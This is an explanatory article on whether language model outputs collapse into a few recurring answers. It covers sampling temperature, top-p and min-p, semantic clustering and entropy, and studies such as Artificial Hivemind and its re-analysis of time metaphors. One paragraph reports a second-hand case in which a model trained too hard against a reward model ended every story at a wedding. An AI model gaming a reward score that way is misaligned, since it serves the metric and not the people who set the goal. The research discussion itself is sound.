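# Whether language model outputs concentrate into a few attractors at low sampling temperature, and what follows for diversity-based training and evaluation

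## How a language model picks its words, and what concentration means

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The software picks each word partly by chance, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Yet open-ended questions, which have many good answers, often get nearly the same one. An attractor is an answer, idea or phrasing that keeps appearing in repeated samples. The term describes only the outputs and doesn't imply any particular cause.

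Researchers disagree about how many attractors a typical prompt has, how much probability lies outside them, and whether the narrowing is a fault. This matters in practice because much training and testing begins by sampling several responses to one prompt, grouping them, and rewarding or penalising some of the groups.

In a small example from the University of New Mexico's teaching page *The temperature parameter* (2026), faculty asked one model for an unconventional cat name three times at each temperature. At a low sampling temperature of 0.2, all three answers were Sir Whiskerflame, twice with "von Purrington" added. At 1.4, the answers were SpaghettiOs, Zorblax and Sir Whiskerclaw of the Moonlit Mews.

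### From scores to words

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

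The sampling temperature, T, reshapes the probabilities just before each draw. In the standard form, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give, the software divides every logit by T before applying softmax. This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is again one:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i at T = 1, and qᵢ is its probability at temperature T. Values of T below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values above 1 flatten it. The formula changes the ratios between token probabilities, so a token that is twice as probable as another at T = 1 is four times as probable at T = 0.5 and thirty-two times as probable at T = 0.2.

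Suppose a question has three possible answers, each a single token, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Temperature | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 1.1 |

The effective number is the number of equally common answers that would be as diverse as the actual mix. The table calculates it as one divided by the sum of the squared shares. At T = 1 the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, and 1/0.46 is about 2.2. By T = 0.2 the effective number is close to 1, because the model almost always gives the same answer.

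Real responses take many draws, so the sharpening compounds. In a twenty-token response where every step offers one token with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the most likely sequence appears in about 12 per cent of samples at T = 1 and about 78 per cent at T = 0.5. A modest change at each step can therefore turn mostly different strings into mostly identical ones. But temperature never changes which token ranks first at a given step, which limits how much of the concentration it can explain.

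As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one. Always taking the top token is called greedy decoding, and software generally does this when the temperature is set to zero. Greedy decoding works badly for long open-ended text, at least with older models. Holtzman and colleagues found that about 74 per cent of greedy continuations from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, fell into repetition, compared with 0.3 per cent of human passages. This was repetition within a single text, not across samples. Text sampled from the full distribution drifted into incoherence instead, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together hold enough probability that the software eventually draws a bad one.

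Their remedy was top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling. At each step the software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities, and draws a token. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a different cut-off for high temperatures, min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. In one of their examples, a sentence about rainbows, the word "light" has a probability of 98.3 per cent at T = 1 and 34.4 per cent at T = 3. Top-p raises the latter to 38.2 per cent and min-p raises it to 80.9 per cent. It is doubtful whether min-p makes text better or more varied. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the human ratings behind the proposal and found that min-p beat the older methods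 in one of twelve comparisons after correcting for the number of tests.

Both cut-offs set some probabilities to exactly zero, which matters when counting answers. In the three-answer example, top-p at 0.9 keeps A and B, whose probabilities sum to 0.90, and C can never appear, however many samples are drawn. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.06, so it keeps C. If the temperature is first lowered to 0.2, either rule leaves only A, and the draw is no longer random. Many of the studies of diversity sample at T = 1 with top-p at 0.9, so the rare answers they report are only those that the cut-off did not remove.

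The probabilities come from training. A base model is trained only to predict the next word across a large corpus. Post-training is all later training: instruction tuning on example answers, preference learning from judgements of which response is better, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" mostly for post-trained models, and it means that the output concentrates on far fewer answers than are valid.

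### Three meanings of "the outputs concentrate"

The claim that outputs concentrate can mean that one model repeats identical strings, that it repeats the same idea in different words, or that different models produce the same idea. Each meaning needs its own measurement.

Identical strings are easy to count. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that two models of the Qwen family gave the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." But exact matching misses most repetition. The three cat names at T = 0.2 were different strings because one was the bare name and the others began with "How about".

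To catch the same idea in other words, researchers often use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network assigns to a text, such that texts with similar content get similar lists. One treats two lists, a and b, as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a cosine near 0 means the texts have little in common. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt from each model and averaged the cosine over all 1,225 pairs. Pairs of responses to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Researchers disagree about how high two responses to the same prompt must score to count as one idea.

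An average of this kind can be the same for very different distributions of responses. Suppose that two responses score 0.9 if they express the same idea and 0.6 if they answer the same prompt with different ideas. The average over random pairs is then 0.6 plus 0.3 times the sum of the squared shares, where each share is the fraction of responses that express a given idea. The average is 0.75 if two ideas each have half the responses, and about 0.75 if one idea has 70 per cent and thirty others have 1 per cent each. Distinguishing these cases requires grouping the responses by idea and looking at the shares.

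A semantic cluster is a group of responses that mean the same thing, even if their wording differs. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) built these clusters by testing for entailment. Sentence X entails sentence Y if Y must be true whenever X is, and two answers share a meaning if each entails the other. They compared each sampled answer in turn with a member of every existing cluster, in both directions, and started a new cluster if nothing matched. They attached the question to each answer so that "Paris" could match "The capital of France is Paris". A small language model trained to recognise entailment made the comparisons. On 300 hand-labelled cases, it was right 92.7 per cent of the time for trivia questions and 95.5 per cent for questions about a given passage. Later users have to choose a cut-off for the entailment model's probability. For example, in *Evaluating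 Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) required more than 0.5 in both directions.

Mutual entailment is sometimes too strict a test. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a question about when a television service was launched. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The year alone does not entail the full date, so the method counted two meanings where most people would see one. The problem is worse for longer responses, which contain many statements and may agree on only some of them. Two poems that compare time to a river will hardly ever entail each other. For creative prompts it can make more sense to label each response's central idea, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) did in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*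 when they had a language model record what each metaphor compares time to. With either method, the number of clusters depends partly on the rule for grouping responses.

Once the clusters exist, semantic entropy sums up how evenly the responses spread over them:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The sum runs over the clusters, and p(c) is the share of cluster c. This share is the sum of the model's probabilities for the responses in the cluster or, if these are not available, the fraction of samples that fall in it. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the answers are instead "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" with the same probabilities, the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but merging the first two gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.33. Semantic entropy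 has a minimum of zero, reached when all samples share one meaning. A value of zero does not mean the answer is correct. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, found that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Entropy also gives a second version of the effective number, and the two can differ a lot. Ecologists worked out the general formula for counting species, and Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, state it as

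D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

where q sets how little the rare types count. With q = 2 this is one over the sum of squared shares, which discounts nearly everything but the dominant types. As q approaches 1 it becomes the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which weights types in proportion to how common they are. For the two equal ideas above, both versions give 2. For the idea with 70 per cent and thirty rivals at 1 per cent, the sum-of-squares version still gives 2.0, while the Shannon version gives 5.1. A wide gap between the two is therefore a mark of a long tail, meaning many distinct answers that each occur rarely but together hold a noticeable share of the probability.

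Agreement between different models is measured with the same tools, applied to pairs of responses from two models. Repetition within each model does not imply agreement between them, because ten models could each repeat a different metaphor. Anyone consulting several models for variety needs to know how much they agree. A method that samples one model and groups its responses depends on repetition within that model.

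### The few-clusters assumption

Methods of this last sort often rely on the assumption, which their users rarely state, that responses to a prompt fall into a few distinct natural groups, each large enough to show up in a modest sample. We call this the few-clusters assumption.

For factual questions it looks reasonable. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers to each question, and the average number of distinct meanings ranged from 1.3, for questions about a given passage that the model got right, to 3.9, for trivia questions that it got wrong. These figures are weak evidence about open-ended prompts, which leave far more room for variety. Even for factual questions they are minimum counts, since ten draws can miss a meaning. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) considers a case where the second meaning is half as common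 as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. If there are more than four meanings, ten samples can be expected to miss at least one, even though the rarest of five would have about 9 per cent of the probability.

Small samples also make it hard to tell how responses are distributed. For example, one prompt might have a single attractor that takes every response, a second might have two answers at 50 per cent each, and a third might have one answer at 70 per cent and thirty others at 1 per cent each. In a sample of five responses, the first prompt always gives five alike. The second gives at least four alike in 37.5 per cent of cases, and the third gives at least four copies of its main answer in about 53 per cent. Five matching responses could therefore come from any of the three prompts, while four matching responses and one different one rule out only the first.

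The main question here is which of these shapes real prompts produce, because each calls for a different method. If one attractor takes all the probability, drawing more samples is a waste, and a method that penalises the attractor has no sampled alternative to replace it with. A few balanced clusters are easiest to work with, because a modest sample contains all of them, and one can compare them, keep some and penalise others. With a long tail, alternatives exist, but a sample will usually miss any particular one. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent is absent from ten samples about nine times in ten, so if that answer is the undesired behaviour, a ten-sample test will usually pass the model. Schaeffer and colleagues draw a similar distinction for people who want more variety. If a model had two clusters and no tail, only a change to the model could add a third, whereas if it had a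 tail, a better prompt could bring out other answers it already produces occasionally.

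## The case that outputs fall into a few attractors

On this view, a model has only a handful of answers to a typical open-ended prompt, and drawing more samples, adding randomness, rewording the question or switching to another company's model mostly produces the same ones. The idea began with odd behaviour in a single OpenAI model in 2022, and larger studies have since measured the effect.

### Where the idea came from

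In 2022, a pseudonymous researcher, janus, asked two OpenAI models for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The base model, davinci, gave the numbers fairly even probabilities, with a slight bump at 42. The post-trained, instruction-following model, text-davinci-002, gave 97 by far the highest probability. Rewording the request often changed the most likely number, usually to 33 or 42, but that number still had a probability of between about 10 and 70 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent under an even spread. If the prompt described a fair die, the highest number was the most likely.

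The ranking of the numbers in text-davinci-002 looked unrelated to the ranking in davinci. Temperature cannot reorder tokens, so no temperature setting would turn one distribution into the other. The prompt also had a large effect. When janus laid the request out as a Python session, text-davinci-002's distribution over the numbers became fairly uniform, more so than davinci's.

Questions in ordinary language gave similar results. At a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 repeatedly answered "Are bugs real?" with the reply that there is no one answer to this question, and many of the tokens in that reply had probabilities above 99 per cent. janus also asked for joke stories about a lawyer hired by an AI system. In almost every version, the lawyer walked out early in the story. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained the model on many such stories, so a memorised template is a poor explanation.

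janus called these recurring answers attractors, and meant something stricter than repetition. In the mathematics of dynamical systems, an attractor is a state to which a system returns after a push. The test was to supply the push: janus changed some words in the middle of an answer by hand and let the model carry on from there at temperature zero. In one trial the new second sentence had some people believing in bugs because they naively took shadows for substance. The reply still closed with exactly the same sentence as before, which left it up to the individual to decide whether to believe in bugs. It took several edits before one broke the pattern. janus found nothing comparable in davinci, even at low temperatures.

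One observer picked these few prompts because they were striking, and "Are bugs real?" has two main answers rather than the one it first appears to have, which is still very few. For the bare question, a reply that opened with "Yes" had about 38 per cent of the probability, and one that simply stated that bugs are real had another 12 per cent. The "no simple answer" reply had about 36 per cent.

Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus about a more extreme case. A team there had trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model, a second network that scored how positive the text was. Every story the GPT model wrote then ended up at a wedding party, whatever opening the team supplied. Most of the transitions made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one with a wedding in it. This model had a single attractor for all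 prompts, whereas text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different prompts. The account is second-hand, and the team tried only openings from fiction. The reward model may also simply have scored weddings higher than any other happy event, so that a wedding earned the top score from any starting point. The case shows how far outputs can concentrate when a model is trained too hard on a single score, but not how far they concentrate in the models that people use.

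janus at first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from people's judgements. That was a mistake, as janus explained in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 by a simpler method, fine-tuning on demonstrations that people wrote and on model outputs that labellers had rated seven out of seven. Most of those outputs came from earlier post-trained models, and OpenAI did not specify how it had trained them, so RLHF may still have had an influence at one remove. A later analysis, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found the effect stronger in text-davinci-002 than under RLHF. The observations survive the correction, since they concern what the model produced and not why.

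### Fifty answers to each of a hundred questions

Because a few striking prompts cannot show how common the behaviour is, proponents of this view cite Jiang and colleagues, who drew their questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. A language model sorted 37,426 short English queries into 26,070 that allow many good answers, 8,817 that do not, and a remainder in neither group. Of the open-ended queries, 58 per cent asked for creative content and about 15 per cent for ideas, so such requests are a large part of what people want from chatbots.

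The experiment used 100 of the open-ended queries, all checked by people, and collected 50 responses to each query from each of more than 70 models, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The main results cover 25 of these models, the largest or strongest in their families. The average cosine similarity among the 50 responses exceeded 0.8 for 79 per cent of pairs of model and query, and exceeded 0.9 for about 44 per cent.

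How alarming a score of 0.8 is depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues warn that the score for unrelated responses, at most 0.2, only gives a sense of the scale. Two answers to the same question will score well above 0.2 simply because they share a subject. The similarity among fifty people's answers to the same question would be a fairer baseline than the similarity between random pairs of responses.

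Comparisons between models are safer, because the queries and the measure stay the same. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the share of queries whose responses had an average similarity above 0.8 was 24 per cent for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters. It rose to 55 per cent at 3 billion, 66 per cent at 7 billion and 80 per cent at 32 billion, then slipped to 74 per cent at 72 billion. This is the opposite of what one would expect if repetition were a sign of weakness. But small models write worse text, and mistakes make responses differ, so some of their extra variety is probably worthless. The study did not score response quality in these comparisons. The pattern also has exceptions among strong models. The share was 64 per cent for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and 87 per cent for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

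Jiang and colleagues have some evidence against the idea that the models repeat themselves because one answer is best. They had 25 people rate each of 15 responses to each of 50 queries, and 25 people choose between the two responses in each of 500 pairs. The raters often disagreed about which response was better, and many responses had similar average ratings. Reward models followed the human ratings less closely for these similarly rated responses, which is one reason to suspect that training arbitrarily favours one good answer over others.

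Word counts from the Divergent Association Task, a psychological test of creativity, are easier to interpret than embedding scores. The test-taker tries to list ten words that are as different from one another as possible, and the scorer keeps the first seven valid ones. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the test to six post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at least 120 times at each of three temperatures (0.9, 1.0 and 1.2). On average, 25.5 per cent of the words, or nearly two in each list of seven, came from the model's own ten most frequent words.

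When the prompt encouraged creativity, the same models' individual lists averaged about the 88th percentile of human scores. The repetition appears only across lists, so someone who sees one list would notice nothing wrong.

Three quarters of the words came from outside the top ten, so this may not count as "a few attractors". Schapiro and colleagues were testing a way to make models more varied by strengthening a small set of network weights that matter more under creative prompts than under plain ones. This cut the favourite words' share by about 10 percentage points and raised the Shannon entropy of the words by 0.59, or 10 per cent. The original entropy must therefore have been about 5.9, which corresponds to an effective number of several hundred words. The models did have favourites, but they also used a very broad vocabulary. Total collapse would be hard to find in this task because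 it demands different words, so no word can take more than a seventh of the total unless a list repeats it.

### The same answers from different models

Jiang and colleagues regard the agreement between models as their more worrying result. This agreement limits how much variety a person can get by consulting several models. The average similarity between two models' responses to the same query ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, had an average similarity of 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with Alibaba's qwen-max.

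Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked for a short description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Rewording a query did not remove such overlaps. In the best-known example, 1,250 metaphors about time from 25 models seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers, though Schaeffer and colleagues have since disputed that reading.

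To measure how much the models' answers overlap, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 responses to each query, picked out the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had produced them. The 50 came from about eight models on average, and from more than ten for some queries. They would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answer.

Models still differ, since GPT-4o's responses had an average similarity of 0.88 with one another and 0.75 with those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of the similarity between models must also come from the shared question. But the word-association test also found similarity between models, and it doesn't use embeddings of whole responses. Schapiro and colleagues found 19 words that were among the thirty most common in at least three of their six models. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" made the top thirty in all three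 model families they tested, from Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba. English has tens of thousands of nouns, so independent habits would hardly ever overlap like this.

Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. Possible causes include shared training data and text from one model ending up in another's training data. Either way, developers who train a new model on the outputs of several existing ones for variety may get much less than they expect. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In the announcement from the Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science school, co-author Yulia Tsvetkov warned of "shared blind spots and correlated errors" in fields such as medicine and science. The study measured similarity, not errors, so her warning describes a possible consequence rather than a finding.

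### Claims about the world

The work above treats each response as a single unit, but a long answer on a factual subject can repeat some statements and vary others. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) therefore split responses into individual statements. They tested 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, including general controversies and the history and public figures of 12 countries. For each topic, they used 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay, from a collection that reflects how people write to chatbots. The temperature was again 1 and top-p 0.9.

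A language model then split each response into separate claims, three sentences at a time, producing 70 million claims from 1.7 million responses. The researchers grouped the claims by mutual entailment, the same test Kuhn and colleagues used for whole answers, and broke up the larger groups in a second pass. They then used Shannon entropy to compute the effective number of claims for each system and topic.

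Comparing these numbers directly can understate the differences between systems. If one system can produce a hundred distinct claims about a topic and another can produce ten thousand, a sample of a thousand claims from each will contain nearly everything from the first but only a fraction of what the second can produce. To correct for this, Wright and colleagues estimated coverage, the share of a system's full output that the claims in the sample account for. In a large sample, coverage is roughly one minus the fraction of claims that appear only once. If a quarter of the claims appear only once, coverage is about 75 per cent, and the next claim has about a one-in-four chance of being new. They then removed claims at random from the better-covered samples until all the systems had equal coverage.

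For comparison, they ran the text of the top 40 Google results for each topic through the same process. Every model scored below the search results, even though the search figure is probably an underestimate, since coverage was much lower for the web pages than for the models. Because the web pages come from many different writers, this comparison partly provides the baseline that the similarity studies lack.

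GPT-5, the most varied model in the study, was moderately less varied than Google search, which doesn't look much like collapse. According to the University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), GPT-5's information was at least 18.7 per cent less varied than Google's. On that wording, search is about 23 per cent more varied than GPT-5. If 18.7 per cent were instead the margin by which search exceeds GPT-5, the model would be only about 16 per cent less varied than search.

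The claims do not reduce to a handful either. Wright and colleagues show the five most common claims for each of four topics, pooled over all the systems, and the fifth is about half as frequent as the first. They call this a rapid decline, but if a few attractors held nearly all the probability, frequency would have to drop far more steeply after the first few claims. The leading claims are broad statements about the topic, and the study does support a weaker version of the view, that models keep returning to the same general points even when the requests vary in 200 ways.

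Within most model families, though not Qwen, newer releases made more varied claims than older ones of about the same size, which counts against the view that concentration is getting worse. Giving a model passages from web search before it answered also increased variety. Larger models, however, were less varied than smaller ones, as in the similarity results for Qwen2.5. Poor writing is a less likely explanation here, because the method compares statements rather than style. The newest systems in these studies date from 2025, so the studies don't show how far the trend has continued since then.

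### Why holders of the view point to temperature 1

Nearly all of this evidence comes from temperatures close to 1, although people usually associate repetition with low temperatures. Proponents think this strengthens their case. At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, so a low temperature can't explain the repetition. Lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely at each step, so if 50 responses are already much alike at 1, they should be more alike at 0.2. Jiang and colleagues argue that there is little room to raise the temperature, because the text tends to become incoherent.

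janus had tried the higher settings on "Are bugs real?". At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the responses soon turned into gibberish, but until they did, they kept to the line that there is no universal answer. In *mode collapse*, the essayist Gwern goes so far as to call the temperature setting useless in models with this problem.

Jiang and colleagues describe their main setting as highly random, but they combined a temperature of 1 with top-p at 0.9, and that cut-off can create repetition by itself. In the earlier twenty-token example, the most likely sequence made up about 12 per cent of samples at a temperature of 1. Top-p at 0.9 would remove the less likely token, which has a probability of 0.1, at every step, so every sample would be identical. Real text is less regular, but the same effect could explain part of the main result.

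The second experiment weakens this objection considerably. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with top-p switched off, a temperature of 2, and min-p set to 0.1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities. If the software applies the temperature first, any token with at least a hundredth of the top token's original probability survives min-p. In the twenty-token example, both tokens survive at every step, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the most likely sequence falls to about 0.3 per cent of samples. If the models' repetition had come from probability gaps that small, it would have disappeared. Instead, 81 per cent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2 per cent were above 0.8. Fewer were above 0.9. The extra randomness evidently changed the wording more than the content, so "useless" is too strong, but the result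 is the best evidence that the concentration isn't caused only by the choice of settings.

These findings may not extend to low temperatures, because temperature acts on tokens rather than ideas. Suppose that a model can express one idea in 90 ways, each a single token with a probability of 1 per cent, and a second idea in only one way, a single token with a probability of 10 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the first idea gets 90 per cent of the samples. At 0.5, the first gets 47 per cent and the second 53 per cent, and at 0.2 the second gets almost all of them. Lowering the temperature first balances the two ideas and then replaces one attractor with the other. The example is artificial, but many ideas have far more possible wordings than their rivals. Sampling at a temperature of 1 can therefore miss the answer that dominates at 0.2. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Wright and colleagues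 report results for temperatures that low.

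## The case for one dominant answer and a long tail

The similarity scores show that responses to one prompt are alike, but they don't show whether there are two common answers or one very common answer and many rare ones. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues re-analyzed the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* and found one answer in most of the responses and a scattering of others in the rest. Their re-analysis tests the few-clusters assumption directly, although its most detailed part concerns a single prompt.

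### Do metaphors about time form two clusters?

Jiang and colleagues collected metaphors about time from 25 models, plotted their embeddings in two dimensions, and reported just two primary clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using the same embedding network and nearly the same sampling settings. They also tried eleven other topics, such as love, hope and food, which they chose before collecting any data. Each topic had 750 responses.

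Their first check concerned the chart. Jiang and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce each embedding from hundreds of numbers to the chart's two dimensions. This method finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary next most, and so on. The chart keeps only the first two directions. If the responses fell into two tight groups, nearly all the variation would lie along the line between the groups, and the chart would lose very little.

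The first two directions accounted for between 25 and 41 per cent of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding network, and it took 60 to 110 directions to reach 90 per cent. This spread rules out two tight groups but not two loose ones, because embeddings of ordinary text nearly always spread over many directions. Even the two-dimensional chart showed about six groups for the topic of time, which was among the most concentrated of the twelve topics.

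The second check was to let software count the clusters, using more of the embedding than the chart does. The three methods have different ideas of what a cluster is:

- A mixture model assumes that the responses come from some number of round clouds. It tries many numbers and picks the one that fits best, after a penalty for each extra cloud.
- A density method looks for places where at least 15 responses lie close together, and it treats stray responses as noise.
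- A graph method links each response to its 20 nearest neighbours and estimates how many loosely connected groups the links form.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran all three on older responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared. These were 2,150 answers to the time prompt from 43 models with public weights. Because larger samples tend to yield more clusters, they then drew samples of 750 from the older responses to match the size of their own.

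| Method | Newer models, range over 12 topics | Newer models, time | Older models, time (2,150 responses) | Older models, time (750 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 22–41 | 31 | 42 | 16–18 |
| Density | 6–17 | 11 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Graph | 4–23 | 14 | 4 | 1–3 |

A second version of the mixture model, which used more of each embedding, found between 20 and 52 clusters. None of the results for the newer models favour two clusters. The results for the older models are less clear, because two of the three methods found three clusters or fewer once the sample was the same size.

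The counts also differ so much that it is hard to believe any of them is the natural number of clusters. The density method found a median of 32.5 clusters per topic when the minimum group size was five responses, and four when the minimum was 50. With some coarse settings, it found exactly two on the older responses. Anyone who groups responses by their embeddings is therefore partly choosing the number of groups, and can usually find settings that produce a small number if their method requires it.

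### What the responses compare time to

Reading the responses is the more direct way to test whether they share two ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, record everything that each of the 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. The responses contained 37 different comparisons, 23 of which appeared in fewer than seven responses each.

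These percentages add up to more than 100 because 132 of the responses offered the user several metaphors to choose from. These lists make the tail much longer, since 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in them, and they came from only five of the 15 models. The effective number of metaphors, calculated from Shannon entropy, was 6.23 across all the comparisons and 1.86 among the 617 responses that gave only one. Of those responses, 85.1 per cent used the river, 5.2 per cent the pickpocket, 3.9 per cent the weaver and 3.6 per cent the sculptor.

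For the committed responses, which contain only one metaphor, the effective number based on squared shares is about 1.4, calculated from the same counts. Two equal clusters would give 2 on either version of the measure. These responses are therefore more concentrated than Jiang and colleagues described, with about 15 per cent of them in the tail.

The river was even more common in the older responses, appearing in 90.2 per cent of them. A thief was second with 4.5 per cent, and weaving had 3.3 per cent. Much of the tail again came from one model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which answered with long brainstorming lists and supplied more than a third of all the comparisons in just 50 responses. Among the 1,995 responses with exactly one metaphor, 92 per cent used the river and only 13 used weaving. The original chart was based on a different set of 25 models, so weaving may have been more common there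 than among these 43, but it would have to have been far more common to count as a second main cluster.

The labels seem reliable enough to support so large a difference. A separate copy of the labelling model, which saw only the text, identified the main metaphor in 100 responses from each set. Counting synonyms as matches, that metaphor was among the original labels for all 100 of the newer responses and 96 of the older ones. All the checkers were language models, but it is not hard to judge whether a sentence compares time to a river.

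It is harder to decide how finely to divide the metaphors. Merging "ocean" and "tide" into "river" would make the leading answer even more dominant. But "river" could also be split, because the labelling model found that the newer responses used it to make 49 different points, such as that nobody can keep a moment. This may be why the mixture model found 31 clusters where the labels show one main answer, since many of its clusters could be different ways of writing about rivers. Someone who wants a fresh image would call these responses repetitive, but someone interested in what they say about time might not.

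### How far the pattern extends

The detailed labels cover only time, which is an unusually narrow topic. Of the twelve topics, it had the highest average similarity among one model's responses. To compare all the topics more roughly, Schaeffer and colleagues had the labelling model assign one core idea to each of 100 responses per topic, and they counted an idea only if it appeared at least ten times. They did this twice with different samples.

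"One dominant answer and a long tail" describes only three of the topics well. The most common idea accounted for 72 per cent of the responses about change, 68 per cent of those about time and 63 per cent of those about the Internet. On every other topic, it accounted for no more than half. Its share was about 41 per cent for love, 24 per cent for hope, silence and food, and 23 per cent for nature.

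On average, between three and four ideas per topic reached the ten-response minimum, and together they accounted for about 80 per cent of the responses. This is closer to the few-clusters assumption than the results for time are. But the other 20 per cent fitted none of these ideas, and ideas with fewer than ten responses weren't counted, so these figures don't measure how long the tail is.

All these figures pool 15 models, so they could include several ideas just because each model had a different favourite. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each model has its own tail. For time, some models seem to have much more of a tail than others, since none of the five OpenAI models produced any menus.

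*Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) covers a wider range of questions, the 100 queries from *Artificial Hivemind*. It compares different models' ranked lists of answers and finds more agreement than chance would produce on 93 of the 100. Some of the questions are narrow, and some contain wording that steers the answer. Others have many further answers that appear only when someone asks for more or gives the model a persona. Time metaphors are among the widest of the 100 queries by this measure, although they are among the narrowest of Schaeffer and colleagues' twelve topics. The measures differ, but the contrast suggests that metaphors as a whole leave more room for different answers than most things people ask chatbots.

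### How similar are two different ideas?

A high average similarity score doesn't prove that responses repeat one idea if a river metaphor and a thief metaphor also get a high score. Comparing that average with the median of about 0.11 for responses to unrelated prompts doesn't prove it either, because responses to the same prompt could easily score higher than that while expressing different ideas.

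Schaeffer and colleagues used the older models' responses to measure a more demanding baseline, the similarity between responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas. For 50 prompts, they grouped the responses by embedding and compared pairs from different groups. The median similarity was 0.72. This method is partly circular because the same embeddings define the groups and measure the similarity, so for 15 of the prompts they had a language model sort the responses by idea from the text alone. The median was then 0.70.

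A cosine similarity of 0.8 is at the 99.95th percentile for pairs of unrelated responses. But among pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, 32 per cent exceeded 0.8 under the first method and 20 per cent under the second. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question.

Even in the high-temperature experiment in *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2 per cent of response pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, compared with 20 or 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas. This gap gives a rough minimum for how often two responses share an idea. If every pair with a shared idea scores above 0.8, then between 43 and 52 per cent of all pairs must share one to bring the total to 61.2 per cent. If some of those pairs score lower, the proportion must be higher.

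The chance that two random responses share an idea equals the sum of squared shares. The effective number on that version would be about two or less, which fits either two equal ideas or one dominant idea with a tail. This calculation is only a guide, because it treats the two sets of pairs as comparable although they come from different models, prompts and sampling settings. Still, it suggests that the better baseline shrinks the original finding without removing it. Newer models show the effect too. The average similarity within one of the 15 newer models was 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues reported for older ones.

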